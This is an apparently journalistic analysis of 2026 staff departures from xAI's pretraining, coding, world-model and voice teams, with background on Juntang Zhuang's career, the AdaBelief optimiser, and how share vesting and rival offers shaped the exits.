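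Some decisions can't be checked quickly. In Microsoft's comparison of data mixes, the small tests gave the wrong answer, and an agent with only those tests would have had the same misleading evidence as the researchers. Records of earlier large runs would have helped, but an agent can use them only if someone wrote them before leaving.

With the help of AI agents, five people may soon be able to train a model that took 50 people in 2025. By then, though, a competitor with 150 people and the same agents will probably have trained a better one.

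## Juntang Zhuang's work and who led pretraining

Juntang Zhuang worked in medical imaging before he moved to language models. He did his doctoral research at Yale University in the group of James Duncan, who works on computer analysis of medical images. Zhuang lists 16 papers from 2018 to 2022 on his website. He is the first author of 13, and Duncan is a co-author of 14.

Many of Zhuang's early papers are about autism. He and his colleagues used brain scans to estimate how severe a patient's autism was and to predict how well they would respond to a behavioural therapy. Other early papers are about segmentation, which means marking out the organs or objects in an image.

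From 2020 the papers are about training neural networks in general. Two of them deal with a kind of model that computes its output by following a differential equation through many small steps. Training one requires the values from every intermediate step. Storing them takes a lot of memory, and working backwards to recover them usually introduces errors. In *MALI* (2021), Zhuang and colleagues used a stepping rule that can be reversed accurately, so the software could recover the values instead of storing them. Engineers who train large language models face a similar choice, and often discard intermediate values and recompute them to save memory.

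Zhuang's last listed paper, a 2022 collaboration with researchers at Google, presents a training method that looks for parameter values around which the loss stays low, on the theory that this helps a model perform better on new data. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising photographs, the method raised one model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser.

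### His credits at OpenAI and xAI

Zhuang's website is also the main source for his career in industry. Several of his claims can be checked against contributor lists that OpenAI published, and they match.

Zhuang calls himself the "first contributor" to OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search by meaning. OpenAI's January 2024 announcement of its new embedding models lists him first among the contributors, in non-alphabetical order.

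Zhuang says he was a "primary contributor" to DALL·E 3, an image generator from 2023, and OpenAI's credits use the same term. The credits list four other people above the primary contributors, under core research. Zhuang is the eighth of 15 authors on the accompanying paper, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*.

He is also an author of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which each have hundreds of authors. The system card lists them alphabetically by first name, so it confirms that he worked on GPT-4o but not that he was a "core contributor".

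Zhuang describes himself as the "sole inventor" of the long-context algorithm in GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. That model could take in 128,000 tokens at once, about four times as many as the longest version of GPT-4. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so four times the text means roughly 16 times the comparisons. Models also tend to do badly on passages much longer than those they were trained on. OpenAI never explained how it dealt with these problems in GPT-4 Turbo, or who solved them, so the only evidence for Zhuang's claim is his own statement. Even if he invented the algorithm alone, many others may have helped build and test it.

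No public record confirms Zhuang's xAI work either. He lists himself as pretraining lead for Grok-2 mini and a core contributor to the larger Grok-2, but xAI did not publish a contributor list when it released the two models in August 2024. His account does fit the dates. If he was still at OpenAI around the time of the embedding announcement, he probably moved to xAI in the first half of 2024, before the models' release.

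The website covers nothing after that. It does not mention Grok 3 or Grok 4 and still lists xAI as his employer, so he has probably not updated it for a long time. He has published no account of his job for the almost two years that followed, including the period just before he left.

### AdaBelief

Zhuang wrote *AdaBelief Optimizer* (2020) with six colleagues at the end of his time in medical imaging. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, chose it as a spotlight paper, which, according to his website, put it in the top 5%. Programmers added the method to several widely used software libraries.

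AdaBelief changes one term in Adam, the optimiser that the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba had helped to invent six years earlier. Both methods start from the gradient, g, which measures how quickly the loss would change if one parameter changed. A gradient from a single batch of text is noisy, so both keep a running average of recent gradients, m. With the usual settings, the software updates it at every step like this:

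m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

The two methods then scale the step differently. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient, v:

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g^2

step = α × m/√v

AdaBelief keeps a running average of the squared difference between the gradient and m:

s ← 0.999s + 0.001(g − m)^2

step = α × m/√s

Here α is the learning rate, and the optimiser moves the parameter by one step in the direction that lowers the loss. (Both methods also include a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.)

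The name comes from treating m as a prediction of the next gradient. The optimiser "believes" the new gradient and takes a large step if it is close to m, but takes a small step if it is far from m.

Suppose one parameter has a nearly steady gradient that goes 0.11, 0.09, 0.11, 0.09 and so on, while another has a gradient that keeps changing sign: 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1. After many steps, the averages settle at about these values, ignoring signs:

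| Gradient | m | √v | √s | Adam's step | AdaBelief's step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearly steady | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0095 | 1.0α | 10.6α |
| Alternating | 0.0053 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.053α | 0.056α |

AdaBelief moves more than ten times as far as Adam with the steady gradient. Both methods barely move with the alternating one, because the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in m.

Raising Adam's learning rate tenfold would also produce the larger step, but it would enlarge the steps for every parameter, including those with erratic gradients, whereas AdaBelief enlarges them only for parameters with steady gradients.

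The difference between the methods is often much smaller than in this example. Over many steps, s is roughly v − m^2. When a gradient is mostly noise, m^2 is tiny compared with v, and the two methods take almost the same step. If m is a tenth of √v, AdaBelief's step is about 0.5% longer than Adam's. Gradients in language-model training are usually very noisy, so swapping one method for the other may change little.

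A very steady gradient causes a different problem. As s approaches zero, the step becomes very large, and the tiny constant meant as a safeguard starts to determine its size. The instructions for Zhuang's code recommend constants from 10^-8 for image classifiers down to 10^-16 for some language models, so users have another setting to tune.

When the paper came out, people who trained image classifiers often preferred plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all parameters. SGD was slow and needed careful tuning, but models trained with it often did better on new images than models trained with Adam. Zhuang and his colleagues wanted a method that trained as fast as Adam and produced models as accurate as SGD's.

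AdaBelief nearly matched SGD's accuracy on ImageNet. A small image classifier trained with AdaBelief was right 70.08% of the time, compared with 70.23% for SGD and 67.93% for AdamW. Plain Adam scored 63.79%, but the AdaBelief team took that figure from an earlier paper, and another group had reached 66.54% with Adam on the same model. So at least part of AdaBelief's lead over Adam came from using a low score for Adam.

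The team also tested AdaBelief on image generators and language models. It gave the best results for two of the three language model sizes and did well on the third. But these were small models of an older type, called LSTMs, trained on about a million words, and a large model now trains on millions of times as much text.

Independent tests were less favourable to AdaBelief. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2021), Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig compared it with 14 other optimisers on eight tasks. They found that none was consistently best and that Adam remained a strong choice. Trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one.

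By 2025, researchers comparing optimisers for language models had mostly stopped including AdaBelief. It was missing from both of that year's large comparisons, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang, and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi. Its absence shows that few people still saw it as a contender, but not that it would have done badly.

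Wen and colleagues tested ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Inventors of new optimisers had often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Much of that advantage disappeared once the researchers tuned AdamW properly. The best optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

The fastest methods in that study work on whole tables of parameters at once, whereas Adam and AdaBelief treat each parameter separately. The best known is Muon, which adjusts an update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Arcee used Muon to train Trinity Large. Semenov and colleagues, though, got some of their best results from a variant of Adam called AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients.

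No public document shows that xAI used AdaBelief to train Grok, and by 2026 it would have had little reason to. The paper does show that Zhuang had studied in detail how an optimiser behaves and how its settings can go wrong, which is useful knowledge when a training run becomes unstable.

### Kroiss, Chaplot and Zhuang

Within about two months in 2026, different reports named three people as the head of pretraining at xAI.

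Manuel Kroiss was the first, according to The Next Web in late March.

The next pretraining lead was Devendra Chaplot, who left Thinking Machines for xAI in March, according to The Next Web (2026). An April memo reorganised the engineering staff, and Chaplot "will lead pre-training", according to 1001rss' *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, which appears to be a copy of a Business Insider article. He had also worked at Facebook and the French company Mistral, where he co-wrote the papers on its Mistral 7B and Mixtral models, so he knew how to build a base model.

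In mid-May, the Market Briefs summary of Wayt's article in The Information described Zhuang as the team's lead and said he had left. The free part of the article doesn't name him.

These accounts can all be true. The simplest explanation is that Zhuang ran the team day to day under a more senior manager, Kroiss until March and Chaplot from April. Kroiss also ran coding and infrastructure, so he would have needed someone to oversee base model training. Zhuang had apparently done that work at xAI since 2024. Chaplot was new and would have needed someone who knew the existing code and data.

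The three may also have held the same job one after another. In May, Market Briefs reported Zhuang's exit without saying when it happened, and Wayt's count goes back to February. Zhuang might have taken over when Kroiss left, then left himself before the April memo, with Chaplot replacing him. Zhuang would then have led the team for only a few weeks, unless Kroiss had handed it over well before leaving the company.

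It is less likely that Kroiss, Chaplot and Zhuang led pretraining in that order, because Chaplot would have had to give up the post within about a month and Zhuang would have had to leave almost immediately after taking it.

Part of the confusion may come from AI labs giving the title "lead" to many people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* names Jakub Pachocki as overall lead for pretraining, but about a dozen other people on the same list are leads, co-leads or vice leads for areas such as data, hardware and the optimiser. One of them, Kyle Kosic, who later co-founded xAI, was the lead for "uptime and stability". Labs also appoint leads for particular models, as xAI seems to have done with Zhuang and Grok-2 mini. A reporter who hears that someone was "the pretraining lead" may not learn whether that person led all pretraining, one part of it, or the work on one model.

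Accounts of the more senior jobs also differ. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Tony Wu, was responsible for foundational models and reasoning until February and reported directly to Musk. Foundational models would normally include pretraining, but The Next Web describes Wu as responsible only for the reasoning team. Either Wu oversaw some of Kroiss's work or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

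The April memo split the work further by assigning data pipelines and training workflows to Aman Madaan. Many labs would count these as part of pretraining, so the reported "handful" may not have included his staff.

The explanations imply different losses. If Zhuang worked under Chaplot, the lab still had a head of pretraining when Zhuang left, as long as Chaplot stayed, but it probably lost the person who knew most about how earlier Grok models had been trained. By the time of Wayt's article, Kroiss was gone and Chaplot had been there for two and a half months at most. If Zhuang left before the memo, the lab lost the same experience but had already filled his job by the time the public heard he had left.

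Nobody has published the date of Zhuang's exit or said whether he resigned or was dismissed, and no reliable source gives his next employer. Ashraf repeats Wayt's totals for how many people went to Meta, Thinking Machines and Anthropic but names none of those people, so placing Zhuang at one of the three would be a guess.

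## Departures from the coding, world-model and voice groups

The leaders of the coding, world-model and voice teams left in early May 2026, according to Ashraf's summary of Wayt's article. Ashraf did not name them, so the best clue to their identities is who held those jobs in the months before.

It is hard to tell who held which job because xAI divided its staff in two different ways within about two months. In February, Musk appointed a head for each product. In April, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, split the staff mostly by type of work, with one person over pretraining, another over post-training, and others over products and infrastructure. After that, several people could each be described as the leader of coding or voice.

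| Group | Head from February | In charge from April |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss, until late March | Beibin Li, for post-training |
| World models, part of Imagine | Guodong Zhang, until mid-March | Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu, for image and video training |
| Voice | Aman Madaan, until April | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, for the product |

### Coding

The coding group's main product is an agent that reads the relevant files, changes some code, runs the program, reads any error messages and tries again. A language model makes every decision, so a small weakness has many chances to spoil the result. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.5% it will finish about 61% of the time. The effect is smaller in practice because real agents catch many of their own mistakes, but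 it is why coding groups care about small improvements in the underlying model.

The agent's knowledge of programming languages and software libraries comes largely from pretraining. In March the Financial Times reported that xAI staff were concerned that poor training data had left Grok far behind Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Futurism. "Training data" could mean data for pretraining or for post-training. A coding group can collect better post-training examples by itself, but it needs the pretraining team to make up for a shortage of good code in the base model's data.

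Musk gave Kroiss little time. Babu and Hu reported that at the February meeting where Musk announced the new groups, he said he expected Grok Code to become "state of the art" within two to three months. That meant mid-May at the latest. On 11 March he told a conference that xAI was "currently behind on coding" and would overtake its competitors by the middle of the year, according to The Information's *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*.

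Two co-founders, Zhang and Zihang Dai, left that same week. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Babu (2026) in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*, Musk had blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and taken away his main duties, and Zhang told colleagues he was leaving. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the decision about Zhang. Dai had reportedly left a few days earlier. Babu does not mention what Dai worked on, so it is not clear whether he was in the coding group.

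Zhang took the blame for the coding tool's problems, which is odd because he ran Imagine and Kroiss ran coding. Musk may have moved Zhang to coding after the February meeting, or Zhang may have worked on the product before it. Kroiss left about two weeks later, and no public account connects his exit to the tool's problems.

Milich and Ginsberg arrived from Cursor on the day Zhang announced his exit and were to report directly to Musk. In April, Nicolls put them in charge of the main Grok chatbot, voice and Imagine, although their background had made them look like replacements for the coding leadership. Nicolls gave post-training for Grok Code to Beibin Li, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta, according to 1001rss's copy of the Business Insider article.

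Li therefore had the most senior coding job made public before May. But no public report identifies Li as the leader who left, and that person could instead have run the coding product or a smaller team.

The group's first big launch went ahead despite the exit. On 14 May, the day Wayt's article appeared, the company released its first coding agent, Grok Build, to paying subscribers as an early test, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The people who left that month had probably already done much of the work on it.

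SpaceXAI also offered the model behind the agent, Grok Build 0.1, to outside developers. According to VKTR, a technology site, the company said that the model produced more than 100 tokens a second and was trained specifically for agentic coding, including web development and debugging. SpaceXAI could have trained a new base model or further post-trained an old one, so the launch is weak evidence about the state of pretraining.

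SpaceX bought Cursor in August for $60 billion. Around that time, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to unnamed insiders who spoke to The Information (cited in Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). Both of Musk's deadlines for coding had passed by then.

### World models

An ordinary video generator takes a prompt, makes a clip and stops. A world model has to keep going and react to what the user does. At each moment, t, it estimates

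P(frame t+1 | frames 1 to t, actions 1 to t)

which is the probability of each possible next frame, given everything on screen so far and everything the user has done. If the user of a driving simulation steers left, the likeliest next frame shows the road ahead shifting to the right. The model produces that frame, adds it to the history, takes the next action and repeats. Engineers can train it on recordings of games, for example, by comparing its predictions with what really appeared after each key press.

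Ethan He led a small world-model team inside Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video product. In an interview for the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Video Agent models are next*, he defined a world model as interactive video that runs in real time and lasts a long time. Building one is difficult largely because speed and length require conflicting design choices.

Video contains too much data for a model to handle pixel by pixel, since a single 1,000-by-1,000 image has a million pixels. An encoder first compresses each small patch of the image into a short list of numbers, which serves as a token. The video model usually starts with random noise in place of the new tokens and removes the noise over several steps. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

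Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the encoder can save more space by packing four frames into one set of tokens. But the model must then produce four frames at a time and cannot react between them. At 24 frames a second, four frames last 167 milliseconds. Ethan He put the acceptable delay for a live conversation at about 200 milliseconds, so grouping the frames could use up most of it. A fast shooting game needs a reaction within a few milliseconds. Encoding every frame separately removes that wait but takes four times as many tokens.

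The token problem gets worse as videos get longer. Before joining xAI in mid-2025, Ethan He worked on Cosmos, a world model made by the chip company Nvidia. Cosmos used 50,000 to 60,000 tokens for five seconds of video. At that rate, a minute takes at least 600,000 tokens and an hour at least 36 million.

The solution that takes the least computation is to keep only the last frame and continue from there. The model then has no record of what a character looked like once the character leaves the shot, and the picture gets worse with each continuation. Grok Imagine's video extension feature, which the world-model team built as a first step, instead uses all the earlier clips, so it can keep a speaker's voice and appearance the same. Ethan He also helped build a feature that lets users supply up to seven reference images of people, objects or places to appear in a new video.

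Ethan He described another approach from a research paper on a method called FramePack, which stores recent frames in full and shrinks older ones. If each second of video gets half as many tokens as the second after it, the total never exceeds twice the tokens for the latest second, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. The model can therefore remember the whole video within a fixed token limit, though its memory of the beginning becomes very faint. He thought models should eventually learn for themselves which parts of the past to look up.

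The world-model team depended less directly on Grok's base model than the coding group did, because image and video models usually have their own large training process. Ethan He would not describe xAI's methods, but he outlined the standard process using Cosmos as an example. Engineers first train an image model, because training on images takes less compute than training on videos and teaches the model what words refer to. They then extend the model to video.

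Language models still contribute a good deal to video generation. Titles and comments on web videos seldom describe what is on screen, so engineers use a model that processes both pictures and text to write detailed captions. People have to write the first captions by hand, and Nvidia asked them for enough detail that a blind listener could picture the scene. Language models can also turn a user's vague request into a better prompt. Ethan He believed most of the recent gains in video had come from better language models. If he was right, a weak Grok base model would slow Imagine's progress too, unless the team used another company's model for these jobs.

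Imagine's engineers also had skills that the depleted pretraining team could have used. Cosmos was trained on tens of trillions of visual tokens, and Ethan He estimated that training a large video model costs about as much as training a medium-sized language model. At Nvidia he had also worked on software for training mixture-of-experts language models, which he said reached 40% compute utilisation, nominally twice Microsoft's figure. Nicolls called xAI's training performance "embarrassingly low" in his April memo, and Ethan He might have helped improve it had he not left.

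Departures from Imagine had begun before SpaceX bought the lab. Patel, an engineer who had a key role in building the product, left in January after nine months, according to Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk’s xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026). That departure was too early to be included in Wayt's count of more than 50. Hang Gao, who worked on the first two versions of the video model, announced his exit on 11 February in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Zhang left in March, and Bloomberg's story about that week's exits also named Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang. Business Insider reported that xAI had also cut parts of the Imagine team.

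Ethan He was probably the world-model leader who left in early May. His job matched, and he had left by the time of the interview, though he did not say when. The podcast's hosts credited him with leading all of Grok Imagine, but he described a smaller role, and Bloomberg reported that Zhang oversaw the product.

Xuhui Jia, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Yukun Zhu had been running image and video training since April. They may have taken over the world-model work too, but no public report names a successor.

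### Voice

A voice assistant can handle speech in two ways. The older way uses three models in a row. The first turns the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third reads it aloud. This is easy to build and test, but each stage adds delay. The transcript also loses most of the speaker's tone, so the language model may not be able to tell whether "fine" was cheerful or angry.

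In the newer design, the language model takes in and produces sound directly, which requires turning sound into tokens. Suppose a microphone takes 24,000 measurements a second. An encoder might cut the recording into 80-millisecond slices of 1,920 measurements each, and describe each slice with eight entries from a learned catalogue of sounds. That makes 100 tokens a second, compared with three or four for the same speech as text. The language model predicts the sound tokens of its reply one after another, much as it predicts text, and a decoder turns them into audio.

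Ethan He argued that speech suits this method because it is largely a string of words, whereas music varies continuously and is much harder to break into tokens. His interviewers objected that hesitations and tone also matter in speech. Grok Imagine's video model had to handle speech and music together, because it generated sound along with the picture and had to keep the two synchronized.

The design affects how much a voice group needs the pretraining team. With three separate models, engineers can swap in a new version of Grok and leave the speech models mostly unchanged. If the language model handles sound itself, the two teams have to plan together how each new base model will learn the sound tokens, either during pretraining or in a long stage afterwards. It is not clear from public accounts of the departures which design Grok's voice feature used.

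In February, Musk put Aman Madaan in charge of both voice and Grok's main model, which would have made such planning easier. Nicolls separated the two in April, when he moved Madaan to training infrastructure within the company. Aditya Gupta took over general post-training, and Milich and Ginsberg took over the voice product.

The voice leader who left in May probably ran the team day to day under Milich and Ginsberg. This exit is the hardest of the three to check because no published name or farewell post clearly matches it.

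### The November layoffs in the Imagine team

In November, SpaceXAI made much deeper cuts to Imagine. The Information reported about 60 layoffs, which removed most of the team. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) reported in a short item, *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026), that a few employees stayed to keep the product running and users could still access it, but its future was uncertain without a dedicated development team.

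The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* that the company was moving resources to AI coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. Both Chinese items relay existing reporting from unnamed sources, probably The Information's, so they do not independently confirm the number.

With these layoffs in November, the company chose to shrink one product. The spring departures, by contrast, included resignations, came from several groups, and happened while the company was trying to recruit. The 60 people "worked on" Imagine and could include designers or product managers, so adding them to Wayt's 50 would not give a total for lost researchers.

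The number does show that the Imagine team still existed after the spring. If 60 people were most of the team, it had fewer than 120 before the layoffs, and probably not many more than 60 if only a few remained. Even 60 is large compared with the "few engineers" who, by Ethan He's account, built the first version in three months in 2025. The company had evidently kept or hired plenty of people after Zhang and Ethan He left.

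Ethan He had predicted that video agents would be a big hit by the end of 2026. In a video agent, a language model plans a film, uses a video model to generate the clips, and edits them together. SpaceXAI's coding and agent staff could still build one with its existing video model, but the company would need a new team to train a better video model.

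## Why people left and where they went

Nobody has published a reason for each of the 50 or so departures. Nolan reported in February that the exact reasons for that month's exits were unclear, and later reporting gave causes only for the group as a whole. The causes also overlap, since an engineer could be exhausted, expect to lose their job in the next round of cuts and have an offer from Meta at the same time.

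### Dismissals

Musk's February post about "parting ways with some people" confirms that the company dismissed some staff, but outlets disagreed about which departures it covered. Geo News' *Elon Musk explains reason behind recent xAI exits* took it to mean the recent departures were involuntary. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* noted that Musk had not specified which exits were voluntary. eWeek's reading is safer because Musk named nobody.

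Resignations and dismissals can also be hard to tell apart at Musk's companies. In *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, a column from the week Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left, Wayt wrote that when Musk focuses on a problem, he either fires people or "makes their lives so miserable they quit". Guodong Zhang, who left in March after reportedly losing his main duties, may be an example.

Musk presented the turnover as deliberate. In March he compared the rebuilding of xAI to an earlier one at Tesla, according to Fortune. But he probably didn't want to lose everyone who left. The lab was recruiting senior engineers in the same weeks, and rivals hired at least 20 of its former staff.

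### Long hours and deadlines

Ashraf relayed The Information's view that a culture of extreme overwork had probably contributed to the exits. Sources also said the lab's deadlines for training models were unrealistic. In February, Nolan had mentioned reports of tension over the pace of product development.

Deadlines like these are especially hard on a pretraining team, because long hours do little to shorten a training run that needs 14 days on the available chips. To meet a shorter deadline, the team can skip some of its small test runs, train on less data or start with known faults. All three make a poor model more likely, and the team will probably get the blame for it. A product team can often meet a tight deadline by dropping a feature.

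Overwork is a less convincing explanation for the timing. Musk's companies were known for long hours well before 2026, and people joined xAI anyway, so something else must have changed that spring or the pressure must have increased. The pressure probably did increase, given Musk's short deadline for the coding group and the new president's criticism of the lab's training in April. Exhaustion also builds up over time, so some people may have reached their limit.

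### Doubt about the company's aims

Some staff reportedly doubted that the company still intended to build leading models. That would matter a lot to pretraining researchers, whose reputations depend on working on large new models and who need thousands of chips to do it.

There were reasons to doubt that making Grok a leading model was a priority. SpaceX was renting out chips that its own researchers might have used, and Musk's main stated reason for the merger was to put data centres in orbit. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June prospectus, his pay changed too. In November 2025 he received an award that would pay out as xAI's valuation rose from $213 billion to $1.3 trillion. SpaceX cancelled it in March 2026 and gave him 302 million restricted shares instead. To receive those, he has to raise SpaceX's market value and complete data centres beyond Earth with an enormous amount of computing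 power, neither of which requires Grok to be a leading model.

The company's spending is the best evidence on the other side. Research and development costs in the AI business rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, and it spent another $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment that year. Those figures predate the merger, but Musk kept promising to overtake the competition, and SpaceX bought Cursor in August. A researcher in April could not have known about that purchase and might reasonably have been more pessimistic than the company's later actions justified.

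### Shares and the stock-market listing

Shares were a large part of pay at xAI, so the merger and SpaceX's June listing changed what people could gain or lose by leaving.

SpaceX paid 0.1433 of a share for each xAI share, equivalent to 0.7165 after its five-for-one stock split in May. The prospectus offered any "eligible service provider" a cash alternative of $75.46 per xAI share, though early reports had described it as an option for some executives. Holders of vested options and stock units could also take the cash. SpaceX paid $2.9 billion in cash when the deal closed, enough for about 39 million xAI shares.

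This let some staff cash in their shares in February and leave. Wu and Ba announced their exits about a week later, and eWeek expected more founders to cash in. How much of the money went to researchers is unknown.

Anyone who took the cash did worse than those who waited. At the offering price of $135, 0.7165 of a SpaceX share was worth $96.73, or 28% more than the cash. iFeng's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026) gives the first day's closing price as $160.95, which made the same fraction of a share worth $115.32, or 53% more than the cash.

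SpaceX also bought back $1.4 billion of its shares from outside investors and from current and former employees between January and March 2026. Because former employees could sell too, nobody had to stay at the company to do so.

What people lost by leaving was their unvested stock. Many had restricted stock units, each of which is a promise of one share at a later date if the person still works there. On one of SpaceX's usual schedules, a quarter of the units vest after a year and the rest vest in equal quarterly parts over the next three years. Take an imaginary engineer who joined xAI on 15 June 2025 with 40,000 units:

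| Last day at work | xAI units vested | SpaceX shares | Value at $135 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 May 2026 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 15 June 2026 | 10,000 | 7,165 | $0.97 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 15,000 | 10,748 | $1.45 million |
| 15 June 2029 | 40,000 | 28,660 | $3.87 million |

By leaving in mid-May, this engineer would have given up a first batch of units worth almost $1 million that was due to vest a month later. A colleague who joined two years earlier with an equal grant would have kept most of it. Juntang Zhuang was probably in between. If he joined in the first half of 2024 on this schedule, about half of his first grant had vested by spring 2026.

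SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026) registered 28.8 million shares, worth $3.9 billion at the offering price, for restricted stock units still outstanding under two xAI plans when SpaceX listed. Split evenly among 1,200 people, roughly the lab's size in 2025, that would be $3.2 million each. The holders probably include staff of X, and senior people would have had much more than junior ones.

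The listing gave people little reason to leave beforehand. It made vested shares easier to sell wherever the owner worked, and unvested shares more worth waiting for. Everyone in Wayt's count had left by 14 May, four weeks before trading began. Those who resigned in April or May gave up stock they might soon have been able to sell, so they must have had a strong reason to leave or a new employer willing to make up the loss.

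The lock-up covered existing shares whoever owned them, so an engineer who had moved to Meta faced the same restrictions as one who had stayed. A lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for a period after a listing, usually 180 days (Fortune, 2026). BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported on 22 May that SpaceX would release shares in stages. Most holders could sell 20% after the company's results for the June quarter, 7% on each of five dates between late August and late October, and 28% after the next quarter's results. They could sell another 10% early if the share price stayed at least 30% above the offering price for long enough. The last shares would be released around 9 December.

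SpaceX did offer some current staff a small extra benefit. It set aside up to 5% of the shares in the offering for selected employees and other people its executives chose. They could buy at the offering price and sell immediately, and anyone who sold at the first day's close made 19%.

The merger also made the value of researchers' shares depend less on their work. Before February, doubling xAI's value would have made an employee's shares worth twice as much. Afterwards, the AI business was worth about $250 billion of a $1.25 trillion company, so doubling its value would have made them worth only 20% more. Staff therefore had less to gain by staying to make Grok succeed, though they would also have lost less if it failed.

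Unvested stock doesn't always keep people from leaving. According to the prospectus, restricted shares that would have been worth $5.7 billion at the later offering price lapsed in 2025, 42 million in all. They were worth almost nothing when granted, so they were probably early xAI stock, and two co-founders left that year. If that is right, a few people gave up fortunes by leaving.

iFeng named seven Chinese engineers who were still at the lab in June. They included Jie Huang, who had worked on Grok 2, 3 and 4, and Ze Liu, who had worked on pretraining for Grok's voice mode. So the lab still had some people who knew how it had built earlier models. Their shares may have helped to keep them, but iFeng offers no statement from any of them about why they stayed.

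### Offers from rivals and known destinations

Ashraf reported that Meta and Thinking Machines offered former xAI staff large pay packages, without giving amounts. Elsewhere, Meta reportedly agreed to pay Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Sam Altman has said that companies offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Most engineers get far less, but a company that can make such offers could easily replace the imaginary engineer's $3.87 million.

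High pay explains where people went better than why they left. Someone who loses a job may well accept an offer from Meta a week later, and the hiring figures would look the same as if Meta had lured them away.

According to Ashraf's summary, at least 11 people went to Meta, at least seven to Thinking Machines and at least two to Anthropic. That leaves about 30 of the 50 without a reported employer. Some of them joined other leading labs or started companies. Others had left only in May and may not have started a new job.

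Some of the 20 may not be among the 50. Ashraf counts Anthropic's hires from the start of the year, so they could include someone who left xAI in January. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists an xAI co-founder among Anthropic's recruits, but Wayt's total excludes co-founders.

Dustin Tran, who had led post-training, joined a start-up called Elorian in June. The lab had put Aditya Gupta in charge of general post-training in April, so Tran had probably given up that role by then. The June start doesn't show when Tran left xAI or whether Wayt counted the departure. Zhuang's destination is still unknown.

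xAI had also been hiring from Meta. iFeng cited a Business Insider report that xAI had hired more than ten people from Meta since the start of 2025. One was Ronghang Hu, who joined in November 2025 and was still at the company when SpaceX listed. Meta hired a similar number from xAI in spring 2026.

### Losses at other labs

Thinking Machines is the closest comparison, because it also lost much of its founding group within months. The Next Web counted five people who went to Meta, three who returned to OpenAI and one, Devendra Chaplot, who joined xAI. It called these nine a majority of the original team, while other accounts put the loss at about a third. The accounts probably differ on who counts as a founder, since nine people are a third of a team of 27 but a majority of any team smaller than 18.

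Some of those people soon moved again. Luke Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026 and had joined Meta by August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Meta had lost its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and cut about 600 jobs in AI research and infrastructure in late 2025.

xAI's losses still stand out. All 11 of its co-founders left, seven of them within eight weeks, whereas Thinking Machines kept its chief executive and chief scientist.

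Retention rates give a rough comparison for ordinary researchers. The Next Web put them at 67% for OpenAI and 78% for Google DeepMind, but did not give the period. If they are annual, a lab with 200 researchers would lose about 18 in 101 days at OpenAI's rate and 12 at DeepMind's. xAI lost more than 50 researchers and engineers in that time. Even if only 30 of them were researchers, xAI was losing researchers more than one and a half times as fast as OpenAI. If the published rates cover more than a year, the difference is larger.

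Thinking Machines also quickly replaced some of the people it had lost. It hired Soumith Chintala, the creator of PyTorch, from Meta and made him chief technology officer. At least seven other recruits came from xAI.

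## New managers, Cursor and the use of SpaceX's chips

In the second week of March, with nine of the 11 co-founders gone, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he and a colleague went back through applications the company had rejected to find engineers. Musk publicly apologised to those who had not got an interview.

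That search could turn up good engineers, but probably not many who had run pretraining at large scale. Few people have done that job, and most of them work for competitors.

### The April memo

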